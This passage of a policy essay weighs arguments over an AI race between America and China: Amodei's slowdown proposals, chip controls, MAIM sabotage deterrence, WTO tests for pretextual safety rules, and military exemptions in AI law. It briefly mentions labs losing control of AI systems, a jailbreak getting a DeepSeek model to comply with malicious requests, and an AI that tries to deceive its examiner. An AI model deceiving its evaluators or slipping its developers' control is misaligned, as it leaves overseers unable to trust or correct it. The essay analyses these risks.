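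If that is roughly right, the present lead already allows a good deal of slowing, and "we need a bigger lead first" becomes a weaker excuse for not slowing down. Supporters of chip controls can fairly reply that the follower's unaided speed is low partly because of the controls. That speed would also rise as China got more chips of its own.

A bigger uncertainty is how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Neither America's current lead nor the one Anthropic hopes for is that long, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate hard. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then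 as slowly as possible without losing.

A national lead also doesn't give any particular company room to slow down. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic risks being overtaken if it slows down, even if the best Chinese company is a year behind both. Amodei's second step is meant to address this by slowing the American companies together.

### Would the rival take fewer precautions?

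Anthropic offers some evidence that an American lead would make AI safer. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model with a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies also often release models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

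These figures cover misuse by customers and openness with the public. They don't show how well a laboratory would control a powerful system of its own. Amodei called for a slowdown because of the danger that a laboratory could lose control of such a system. The incident that alarmed him happened at an American company, and he acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar, less severe ones. American companies may have had these incidents partly because they have the most capable models and so meet the problems first. Chinese laboratories may also have had incidents that they didn't disclose. Still, the record so far gives little reason to assume that whoever is ahead will be careful.

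The other half of the premise, that a close race makes people careless, is more convincing. Anthropic argues that companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. But the race that produced the 2026 incidents was also between American companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A longer national lead would not reduce the danger from commercial racing unless the American companies also agreed, or were required, to slow down.

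### Does a lead bring the rival to the table?

Anthropic says the prospects for talks with China are best when America has a large advantage. The historical record is mixed. America's greater shipbuilding capacity helped persuade Japan to accept naval limits in 1922, but its atomic monopoly did not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

A lead gives leverage only if the leading country is willing to trade some of it away. If Washington keeps its chip controls whatever China does, China can't get them lifted by slowing down. China might still sign an agreement because it fears an accident, or in return for something else, such as trade or access to American models. Those are reasons to try to convince Beijing of the danger as well as to restrict its chip supply.

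A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for limits on AI, models a race between two players. The New Indian Express lists four factors in the model: the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. In the newspaper's reading, Amodei is writing about that world and wants export controls to keep the laggard from speeding up. In the model, though, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to think a catastrophe would do it more harm, not when its chip supply is cut.

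The result depends on how the model represents chips and gaps, so it doesn't prove that controls are useless. They might allow time to persuade Beijing. In the model, though, boasting about the prize can make agreement harder. The New Indian Express quotes Trump saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The more both sides believe that, the fewer agreements either would rationally accept.

### What would oblige the leader to spend its margin?

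Suppose the first three premises hold and America gets its two-year lead. It could use the time to test models or to build better cyberweapons, and it could easily build the weapons while promising to do the testing later. Anthropic itself says a government could deploy a new capability for finding software flaws or for targeting within weeks.

*2028* recommends closing loopholes in the chip controls, stopping distillation, and promoting American AI exports. None of these three policies would require an American company or agency to slow down. In the hopeful scenario, the American lead in 2028 is 12 to 24 months and still growing. If a country used its lead to proceed more cautiously, the lead would shrink or, at best, hold steady. The scenario does mention having time to set rules, but it also describes the "overwhelming" advantage as deterring aggression, which it could do only if it had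 military uses.

Amodei's later essays fill part of this gap. Embedded evaluators could report that a company was breaking its safety promises, which would make such promises easier to believe, but they would not decide how fast the company developed AI. In November he proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing frontier development. If Congress passed a law like this, it would bind companies, but it would not settle how the armed forces used the models they already had.

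He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. Even a perfect record would be evidence only about Anthropic, and the government mostly decides how to use a national lead. Trump has cited the lead as a reason not to slow down.

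A stronger commitment might be a law that makes companies hold back their next model for three months of testing whenever independent estimates put the American lead above nine months (the numbers are made up). The armed forces could not use the model during those months either. The estimates would be disputed and a later Congress could repeal the law, but a rival could see whether the United States was keeping its word. Without something like this, there is always a reason to put off using the lead for testing, because a short lead looks too small to risk and a long one too valuable to give up.

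### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies less on the leader's good intentions. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that a state on the verge of AI far beyond human ability would frighten its rivals, either because it might dominate them or because it might lose control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. If all states know this, the threat of sabotage should deter them from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

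The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would watch the rival's projects, and insiders or hackers might quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and then bomb them. The proposal includes making these steps clear in advance and building data centres away from cities to keep such a conflict limited. It combines deterrence with keeping dangerous AI and chips from terrorists and strengthening America's own economy and armed forces.

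This would give the leading country a reason to hold back that didn't depend on its good intentions. But it would punish only an attempt to pull far ahead. A country that stayed just short of the point that would bring punishment could keep its lead and use it to build drones, without doing any extra safety work.

There are also serious doubts about whether the threat would work. Nuclear deterrence lets a state wait until the enemy has attacked, whereas MAIM requires it to act before the dangerous system exists. Progress in algorithms is hard to see from outside, and rivals might disagree about when a project had gone too far. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor could claim that the competitor's project had done so. Defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty, because even a fair chance of losing a vast data centre might make a government cautious. They can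 also say that states may attempt sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on limits beforehand. But if AI companies guard their secrets as well as Amodei wants, rivals will see less of their work and may be more likely to strike on a guess.

### The Chinese replies

The Global Times commentary that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" accepts that AI could get out of control, but accuses him of turning a shared technical problem into a political one. It says he wants to choke off China first, widen the gap, and only then offer negotiations with conditions attached. It claims the real purpose is to preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of AI governance. The commentary also argues that splitting the world's AI industry in two would make mistakes and loss of control more likely.

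Amodei could answer that he isn't trying to exclude China, since he asks for coordination with it, and that his steps have no strict order. That answers part of the charge. But the restrictions he wants would probably come first in practice, because they can start at once and need nothing from Beijing, while an agreement needs Beijing's consent and a way to check compliance.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, is more generous about Amodei's motives but just as hostile to the plan. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), whose title calls the slowdown a cage for Chinese AI, Hu says he believes that Amodei wants to remove the danger. He thinks Amodei also wants to hold back Chinese models, which are nearly as good as American ones and much cheaper, and needs Washington to do it because Anthropic can't do it in the market. Hu calls this second aim public and strongly held, whereas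 the Global Times found a hidden agenda. His account is close to the definition of a mixed motive and fits what Amodei has written, although the commercial part is a guess.

Asked about Elon Musk and others who wanted to slow AI and saw Chinese strength in AI as a possible security risk, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that spreading threat narratives and stirring up confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. In 聯合新聞網's report, he does not accuse anyone of faking a concern for safety. Stan instead attributes a reply to the commerce ministry. In its headline, "Beijing" calls the plan a Cold War script, but that phrase is the newspaper's own.

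Americans could reply to Guo that a threat can be real even if talking about it is unhelpful. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, accepts this in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper. He says the case for export controls may be sound, but that calling China a "grave danger" makes it harder for the two sides to talk. He would start from what both countries stand to lose.

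### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a *security dilemma* when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The second state responds, the first sees its fears confirmed, and both end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since the same model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it.

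Anthropic's own paper contains a good example. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst responded that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

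Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might negotiate, or it might build faster, steal more or strike first. Individual engineers can fear an American lead too. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who says he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race" and especially doesn't want Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI. Zhang says the post went viral, but one post isn't enough to tell how common this view is in China.

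The standard reply is that a security dilemma exists only if both sides would be content with safety. If China's leaders want to dominate other countries, American restraint will encourage them, and an American lead is deterrence. Amodei's comparison of democracies with authoritarian states is a version of this reply. But China can't verify that a democratic government with military superiority will behave well, and it has to plan for later American governments too. The evidence about what either leadership would do with a decisive lead is too weak to settle the matter.

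### Who promotes the race?

Some researchers think talk of an AI race has helped create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could push developers to cut corners and make cooperation harder, whether or not a race was under way. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive towards superintelligence, and that much of the talk of a race came from American companies and commentators.

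Companies have used the goal of keeping a national lead to argue for policies that would help their own businesses. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones could not freely use copyrighted work. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has argued that selling chips abroad, including to China, keeps America ahead, while Anthropic argues that America should refuse to sell them to China to keep its lead.

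That is a reason to check their claims but, as with states, it is weak evidence of bad faith. Karpf notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A coordinated slowdown might protect its position, but it might also hurt the company a great deal, since it would be slowing down while in the lead. Amodei rejects the accusation that he is protecting his business, and Anthropic points out that Beijing also describes the United States and China as competitors. No public document shows what Anthropic would have asked for if it had thought AI was harmless.

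Even if we knew all of Anthropic's motives, we would not know why the government acts. Anthropic may recommend a policy for safety reasons, and officials may adopt it because they want a stronger army or distrust China for reasons unrelated to AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of managing AI through the chips it needs, which many safety researchers favour. The officials who used this idea may not have shared the worries of the safety researchers it came from.

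### Lower standards in the name of winning

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, think the race has already damaged safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they start with nuclear power and weapons, where Cold War engineers had to show that the risk of a serious failure stayed below a level society had accepted. Defence and other safety-critical systems still face such tests, but they argue that general-purpose AI models have been bypassing them.

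Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations replace established terms and tests with vaguer ones of their own, which focus on speculative catastrophes and the danger of losing to China. They call this "safety revisionism". Compared with those dangers, an unreliable model in a military system can look like an acceptable risk. They argue that accepting that risk makes the United States less secure, because its forces come to depend on systems that fail unpredictably and that an enemy can manipulate. They want military AI to meet the same standards as other defence systems.

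AI companies could reply that the old methods assume a machine with a defined job, while a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses and may develop abilities its makers didn't plan. Nuclear engineers, for example, had no test for a system that tries to deceive its examiner. This is a good reason to add new tests, but a targeting system should still have to pass the ordinary ones. If nobody can show that a model is reliable enough for a weapon, the traditional answer is to keep it out of the weapon, even if a rival might put one in its own weapons first.

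## Which signs separate a pretext from a real safety measure?

Outsiders have to infer a government's motives from the rules it writes and how it applies them, because they can't observe what it would have done if it had thought AI was harmless. Trade judges have inferred motives this way for decades, because a government that wants to protect its own farmers or factories can present an import ban as a health rule. Political scientists have studied the related problem of how a state can convince a rival that it means no harm. Their work and the judges' rulings suggest seven signs that an outsider can check in an AI measure.

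### How trade judges look for a disguised motive

The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization law, forbids most bans on imports and exports, but Article XX makes exceptions for purposes such as protecting health and conserving natural resources. Japan's trade ministry, METI, warns that governments could abuse these exceptions to protect their industries "under the pretext of policy objectives".

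Britain had the same worry during the 1946 negotiations and proposed a condition that became the opening clause of Article XX, which lawyers call the chapeau. The clause, as reproduced in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, forbids governments from using the exceptions for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or for "a disguised restriction on international trade".

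Judges have hardly used the phrase "disguised restriction", though it looks like a test for pretext. Bartels, in *The Chapeau of the General Exceptions in the WTO GATT and GATS Agreements* (2015), suggests that nobody is sure what it means. Some readers have thought that a restriction is disguised if the government doesn't publish it, but Bartels thinks the phrase more likely covers an illegitimate restriction hidden behind a legitimate aim. On his reading, it would at least rule out a measure that a government adopted for openly protectionist reasons, though few governments admit to such reasons.

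Judges have relied instead on the words about discrimination, which they can apply by comparing how a government treats different countries. Bartels lists five disputes in which a government had a legitimate aim but lost because it applied its rule unevenly. The United States banned online gambling services from Antigua and Barbuda to protect public morals, but let some American companies take remote bets on horse races. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres to fight malaria and dengue, since mosquitoes breed in the water that old tyres collect, but kept admitting them from its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc.

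### Shrimp and sea turtles

The most useful trade dispute for thinking about AI was over Section 609, an American law that banned shrimp from countries the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. Turtles drown in shrimp nets, so American boats had to use turtle excluder devices, which let the animals escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, found first that the law served a legitimate aim, and then that the United States had applied it unfairly.

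The judges found several kinds of unfairness. American officials turned away shrimp caught with the approved devices if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. That was hard to reconcile with wanting to save turtles, and suggested that they cared more about getting other governments to copy the American programme. Fourteen countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to adapt and plenty of technical help, while everyone else had four months. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with its neighbours, which showed that it could have tried agreement first, but it made no serious attempt to negotiate with the countries that complained. Governments that applied for certification got no formal hearing, and those that were refused got no reasons and could not appeal.

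The Appellate Body found discrimination, so it saw no need to decide whether the law was a disguised restriction on trade. The United States therefore lost without a finding that protecting turtles was a pretext.

The United States rewrote its guidelines but left the law unchanged. Officials began to admit turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries, and foreign programmes now had to be "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one instead of essentially the same. The government also joined and helped pay for talks on a turtle agreement in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude a treaty before it could impose a ban. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body disagreed, because such a requirement would have given every country in the talks a veto. It held that serious, good-faith efforts were enough if they were comparable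 to those the United States had made with its neighbours.

Malaysia had warned that any country could now offer to negotiate over its own standards, wait for the talks to fail and then impose those standards anyway. A government could do the same with AI. The judges' comparison gives some protection, since outsiders can see whether a government put as much time and money into talks with a rival as with its friends.

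The American response also suggests that shielding American shrimpers from competition was not the main aim, since admitting turtle-safe shrimp from everywhere would have defeated that aim. But the United States made the change after losing a case, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than a voluntary change would have been.

### When the stated reason is national security

Article XXI of the GATT has a separate exception for security. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "time of war or other emergency in international relations". No panel had interpreted this article until Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. From 2016 Russia made Ukrainian lorries and trains detour through Belarus and banned the transit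 of some goods almost entirely.

In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel rejected Russia's claim that no panel could review its decision. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It found that there was, because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation between Russia and Ukraine involved armed conflict. It considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency.

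The panel then considered Russia's security interests. A government may generally define its own, but it must do so in good faith and can't simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. It must also describe the interest well enough to show that it is real. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the description has to be. Russia had said very little about its interests, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because there was a war on Russia's border.

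Finally, the panel asked whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly see them as protecting Russia. It found that they were not, and it left Russia to judge whether they were necessary.

This test is easy to pass. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for choosing closer trade with the European Union, and the panel accepted that as part of the explanation. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article on the ruling, finds "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions and doubts that Russia acted in good faith. The test catches a government that can't connect its measure to any security interest, but one with mixed motives or a well-prepared pretext will usually pass.

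The United States, as a third party, argued that a government's use of the security exception was "non-justiciable", meaning no panel could rule on it. There is a reasonable case for this, since trade panels have no intelligence services and a government may be unable to publish what it knows. Russia told the panel that it had information it could not disclose. But if each government is the only judge of its own security, it can excuse any trade barrier by calling it a security measure. The panel refused to treat the exception as "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". In December 2022 other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency that would justify them, and the United States rejected those rulings.

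China brought DS615, its complaint about American chip controls, in the same month. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China claims that the controls break GATT rules on equal treatment, export restrictions and the fair administration of trade laws. It also relies on WTO agreements covering investment, patents and services. The United States replied that the controls were a matter of national security and did not belong at the WTO, as TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022) reported.

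The complaint has made little progress. WTO members must hold consultations before one of them can ask for a panel, and the latest documents on USTR's page are from February 2023, when the United States answered requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the talks. It refused Russia and admitted Taiwan, which had 26 percent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021 (Taipei Times, 2023). In January 2026 USTR still listed the dispute as pending. Even if China won, little might change. The Appellate Body can't hear appeals because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges. The United States could therefore appeal the ruling and leave it without legal force.

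If a panel did hear the case, the United States could try another part of Article XXI, which covers goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly". That might fit AI chips better than the emergency provision does. But this defense wouldn't depend on AI safety, so a government could win on military grounds without the panel examining its safety claims.

### Gestures that are expensive to fake

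A government that is sincere about safety will want its rival to know it, but an insincere government can make the same claims. The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which is how a government can show that it is serious about a threat. It can *sink costs* by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. Or it can *tie its hands* by making a public commitment that would be damaging to break, perhaps because voters would punish it for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders generally do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely once both sides have committed themselves.

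Andrew Kydd applied this reasoning to reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A state that wants to seem harmless has to make a gesture large enough that an aggressive state would not copy it to lull its rival, but not so large that even a peaceful state would refuse for fear of being exploited. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to admit inspectors and to destroy more than twice as many intermediate-range missiles as the United States, and in 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops. Kydd argues that steps like these convinced Western leaders that Soviet aims had changed. A sceptic could reply that the Soviet Union was running out of money and might have cut its forces anyway, which would make the cuts less informative about its aims.

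To be informative, a *costly signal* has to burden a state with hidden aims more than a sincere one, or threaten something that only the state with hidden aims wants to keep. High spending alone is not enough. A government might spend $10 billion on research into making AI reliable, but more reliable AI also makes better weapons, so a government that cared only about its army might spend the money too.

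*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory to AI. It adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's two. *Instalment costs* are those a government or company keeps paying over time, and *reducible costs* are those it pays up front but can recover later if it behaves as promised. A public commitment to test models ties hands, and building large testing facilities sinks costs. Continuous accounting for the chips in data centres would be an instalment cost. Investment in models that people can interpret is a reducible cost, because such models may later prove useful.

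The CSET study covers military AI, governments' promotion of technology in the service of democracy, and companies. It contrasts OpenAI, whose launch of ChatGPT drew far more attention than its published warnings about risks, with Anthropic, which held back an early version of Claude to avoid speeding up the race. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.) Anthropic gave up potential sales by waiting, which made the delay more informative than a statement would have been, but outsiders still had to take its word for why it waited. The study also warns that rivals can miss or misread signals.

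### How much should a gesture change anyone's mind?

In an invented example, 200 governments claim to fear AI, but only half are sincere and the other half have hidden military aims. Of the 100 sincere governments, 60 would let foreigners inspect their military data centres, compared with 10 of the other 100. An observer who sees a government accept inspection should raise the probability that it is sincere from 50 percent to about 86 percent, because 60 of the 70 governments that would accept are sincere.

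Now suppose that 70 of the sincere governments would ban AI exports to a rival, and so would 90 of those with hidden aims. Of those 160 governments, 70 are sincere, so when a government announces a ban, belief in its sincerity should fall only slightly, to about 44 percent. Export bans suit both kinds of government, so an observer can learn little from a ban about which kind is imposing it.

To update on a gesture, an observer multiplies the odds that the government is sincere by the ratio of two probabilities: that a sincere government would make the gesture, and that an insincere one would. For accepting inspection, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.1, or six. An observer who starts at 20 percent, or odds of one to four, should move to six to four, or 60 percent. Observers who start with different opinions of the government can therefore still disagree about it after seeing the same gesture.

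In this example, refusing inspection is weaker evidence than accepting it, because many sincere governments have secrets to protect. Forty sincere governments and 90 of the others would refuse, so a refusal lowers the probability that a government is sincere from 50 to about 31 percent.

If a government both accepts inspection and bans exports, an observer can multiply the two ratios and get about 82 percent, but only if the two acts are separate pieces of evidence. If every government that accepts inspection also bans exports as part of the same package, the ban adds no information and the answer stays at 86 percent.

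### The seven signs

Nobody knows the real probabilities for AI measures, but an observer can still ask whether a sincere government would be more likely than a cynical one to do what this government is doing.

| Sign | Question to ask | Evidence that helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-binding | Does the measure limit the state that wrote it, at some cost? | Domestic laws, delayed or cancelled projects, the scope of any military exemption |
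| Fit to the hazard | Does the measure cover what causes the danger and leave other things alone? | The stated danger, compared with the list of goods, users and exceptions |
| Checkable evidence | Can outsiders test the state's claims about the danger? | Published tests, incident reports, access for foreign experts |
| Least discrimination | Would a more even-handed rule protect people just as well? | Records of the alternatives officials considered, standards that any country could meet |
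| Consistency | Does the state treat the same danger alike at home, among allies and over time? | Licences for allies, treatment of domestic companies, the timing of changes |
| Terms of exit and entry | What would a restricted state have to do to be free of the limits or to join the group that sets them? | Written conditions, review dates, reasons for refusals, appeals |
| Reciprocal inspection | Does the state accept the checks it demands of others? | Treaty drafts, standing offers, sites that inspectors have actually visited |

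Trade law already has a version of *self-binding*. Bartels notes that a government that restricts trade to conserve a natural resource must also restrict production or consumption at home. Self-binding counts only to the extent that the state gives something up, so a state with a million chips does not bind itself by proposing a worldwide cap of a million. A state that binds its companies but exempts its armed forces gives up little of military value. Still, a sincere government may lack the legal power to bind its own side. In the United States, officials can restrict exports under existing law, but many domestic limits would require an act of Congress.

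To judge *fit to the hazard*, an observer has to know exactly what the government says it fears. If it fears that AI will help terrorists design a virus, a sensible measure would cover models with biological skills and perhaps companies that make DNA to order. A measure that covered software for steering drones and ignored biology would fit a military motive much better. The American refusal of turtle-safe shrimp had the same kind of mismatch. But safety rules are often too broad for innocent reasons. Officials can't yet measure how dangerous a model is, so they may limit something they can count, such as chips, and restrict a lot of harmless work as a result.

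A WTO panel's review of a French ban on asbestos shows what a reasonable demand for *checkable evidence* looks like. Canada, which exported asbestos, accepted that it could cause lung cancer but argued that asbestos sealed in cement posed no detectable risk. The panel required the European side to produce evidence and consulted independent experts. It asked whether a responsible health official would have enough evidence to act, without trying to settle the scientific debate. It ruled for France, finding the evidence sufficient partly because builders and do-it-yourself enthusiasts release fibres when they cut the cement.

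A government could likewise have good grounds to act on AI before anyone has proved that a catastrophe would happen, but it should still be able to show why it is worried. Refusing to publish the evidence can also be innocent, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon might help others make one. In that case, the government could show the evidence in confidence to experts from several countries, including its rival.

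*Least discrimination* allows a measure to treat countries differently when their conduct differs. The asbestos panel let France choose how much protection it wanted and asked whether a measure that interfered less with trade could provide it. For AI, an observer might compare a ban on one country with a rule that any data centre may buy chips if it meets certain security standards. If the rule would give the same protection, the ban needs another explanation. An innocent explanation may be that the country's government poses a greater risk than others because it can make its companies hand their models to the army, or because it has broken earlier agreements. Every government can say something like this about its rival, so the claim needs its own evidence.

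Another sign is *consistency*, both across cases and over time. A state that calls a model too dangerous to export but gives it to an ally with equally poor security is probably not worried only about theft. Trading away a safety rule for a better deal on soybeans would also raise doubts. But inconsistency can have other causes. Brazil exempted Mercosur countries from its tyre import ban after a Mercosur tribunal ordered it to admit their tyres, so the exemption need not have meant that Brazil was lying about the health risk from mosquitoes. Brazil still lost at the WTO, because the tribunal's order had nothing to do with health. Governments also learn, so a rule that changes after new tests may show more concern for safety than one that never changes.

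A government that really fears a hazard should be able to say what would make it acceptable. It might set *terms of exit and entry*, for example by promising to lift a restriction once a foreign laboratory passes specified security tests, and to give reasons and allow an appeal if the laboratory fails. A government seeking advantage would rather keep the conditions vague or set ones its rival could meet only by staying weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fails on entry because it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a bomb before 1967, so no others can qualify. With AI, even a sincere government may be unable to write good conditions, because researchers don't yet know how to show that a very capable system is safe. But it could at least set a date for reviewing the restriction and invite the other side to help write the tests.

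*Reciprocal inspection* is probably the most informative of the seven signs, since a state with a secret military programme has a great deal to lose from it. An offer of inspection has to include the places where such a programme could be, and completed visits are stronger evidence than promises. A sincere state could still refuse a particular kind of inspection because it fears leaks, but it would look more sincere if it proposed a method that revealed less and accepted that method for itself.

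### Why no single sign is enough

A measure can do well on these signs and still be a pretext, or do badly because it was carelessly drafted. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, with its equal limits and exit clause, would do well on most of them, yet Laird and Packard at the Pentagon wanted it to hold the Soviet Union back. The American shrimp law did badly on at least four in 1998, although the judges accepted its aim as legitimate.

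The signs also overlap. A state that exempts its armed forces will probably refuse inspection of military sites as well, so an observer who counts both in full is counting much of the same evidence twice. Governments that know what observers look for can also supply the signs that demand little of them, such as a review date that leads to no change or a tour of a harmless data centre. Signs that would require a cynical government to give up a lot therefore deserve more weight. A safety measure that does badly on several signs, with no good innocent explanation for any of them, gives much stronger grounds for suspicion than one that does badly on a single sign.

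### Recording a mixed motive

Sorting governments into sincere and cynical leaves out the most common case, a government with mixed motives. Suppose an observer begins by thinking that a government is equally likely to be acting purely from fear of the hazard, from mixed motives or on a pretext. Suppose also that the chances of these three kinds of government accepting inspection are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are again invented figures. If the government accepts, the probabilities of the three explanations become 60, 30 and 10 percent. Now suppose the chances of each kind banning exports are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Starting from the same equal odds, a ban changes the probabilities to about 29, 33 and 38 percent. An observer reporting honestly would give all three probabilities, or at least say which explanations remain likely.

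It also helps to judge a measure clause by clause. Imagine that State A requires safety tests for its strongest models, bans their export to State B because they could help someone make a biological weapon, and sells them without conditions to State C, an ally whose safeguards are as weak as B's. Fear of the hazard explains the tests, and both fear and military rivalry explain the ban, but fear does not explain the sales to C. An assessor should record the motive as "probably mixed", give the exception for C as the main reason, and note any officials who wanted different things. The assessor should also record what would change the judgement, such as A closing the exception or offering B the same models once B had adequate safeguards.

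Whatever A's reasons for the ban, an assessor should separately record how much it would entrench A's military advantage. For example, the ban might delay B's armed forces by two years, or hardly at all if B could get an equally good model elsewhere the next week.

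## Do AI safety rules bind the armed forces of the states that write them?

Self-binding is the easiest of the seven signs to check, because laws and treaties have to define what they cover. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the best-known AI rules written to be binding across borders, both exempt the armed forces.

### The exemptions in European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets safety duties for others. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves EU countries' powers over national security unchanged and exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to private contractors as well as armies.

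The Act tightly restricts how police can use facial recognition software to search the crowd in a railway station, but an intelligence service could run the same software on the same cameras for national security without following the Act at all. Recital 24 of the preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, extends the exemption to armies that use a civilian system for military purposes, with or without changes. A company that sells the system to civilians must still obey the Act, so many products that armies buy will have met civilian standards first, though systems that an army builds for itself don't have to meet them.

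The same recital gives the legal reasons (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Defence policy has its own chapter in that treaty and is subject to public international law, which the recital describes as a better framework for military AI.

The division of powers explains why the EU didn't regulate its members' armies, and it would have been an obstacle whatever the drafters thought about AI. But it is no reason for the members not to regulate their armies themselves, and each of the 27 governments could do so through national law.

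A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, thinks the exemption may be narrower than it looks, because it is hard to reconcile with earlier rulings. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments had to respect EU law when they made telecoms companies keep customers' data, even for national security. National security is also hard to separate from ordinary public security, which the Act does cover. A court might therefore apply the Act to some private suppliers, though probably not to an army's own weapons.

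The Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation with 46 members. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is also open to countries outside Europe, and the United States was among the first to sign. Under Article 3(4), "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This wording is almost unchanged from the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which excluded defence from its work. The exemption for national security is narrower. Governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Countries that ratify the convention report to one another on how they apply it, and there are no inspectors.

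American and Chinese rules leave a similar gap. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover the People's Liberation Army. The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, and the Pentagon writes its own rules. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and required senior officials to review new systems. The deputy defence secretary could waive the review if the military need was urgent, and a defence secretary can rewrite the directive.

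### What covers military AI instead

Several weaker arrangements deal with military AI directly.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Is it legally binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, launched by the United States in 2023 | More than 50 states by the end of 2024, without China or Russia | No | Nobody; states may describe their own steps |
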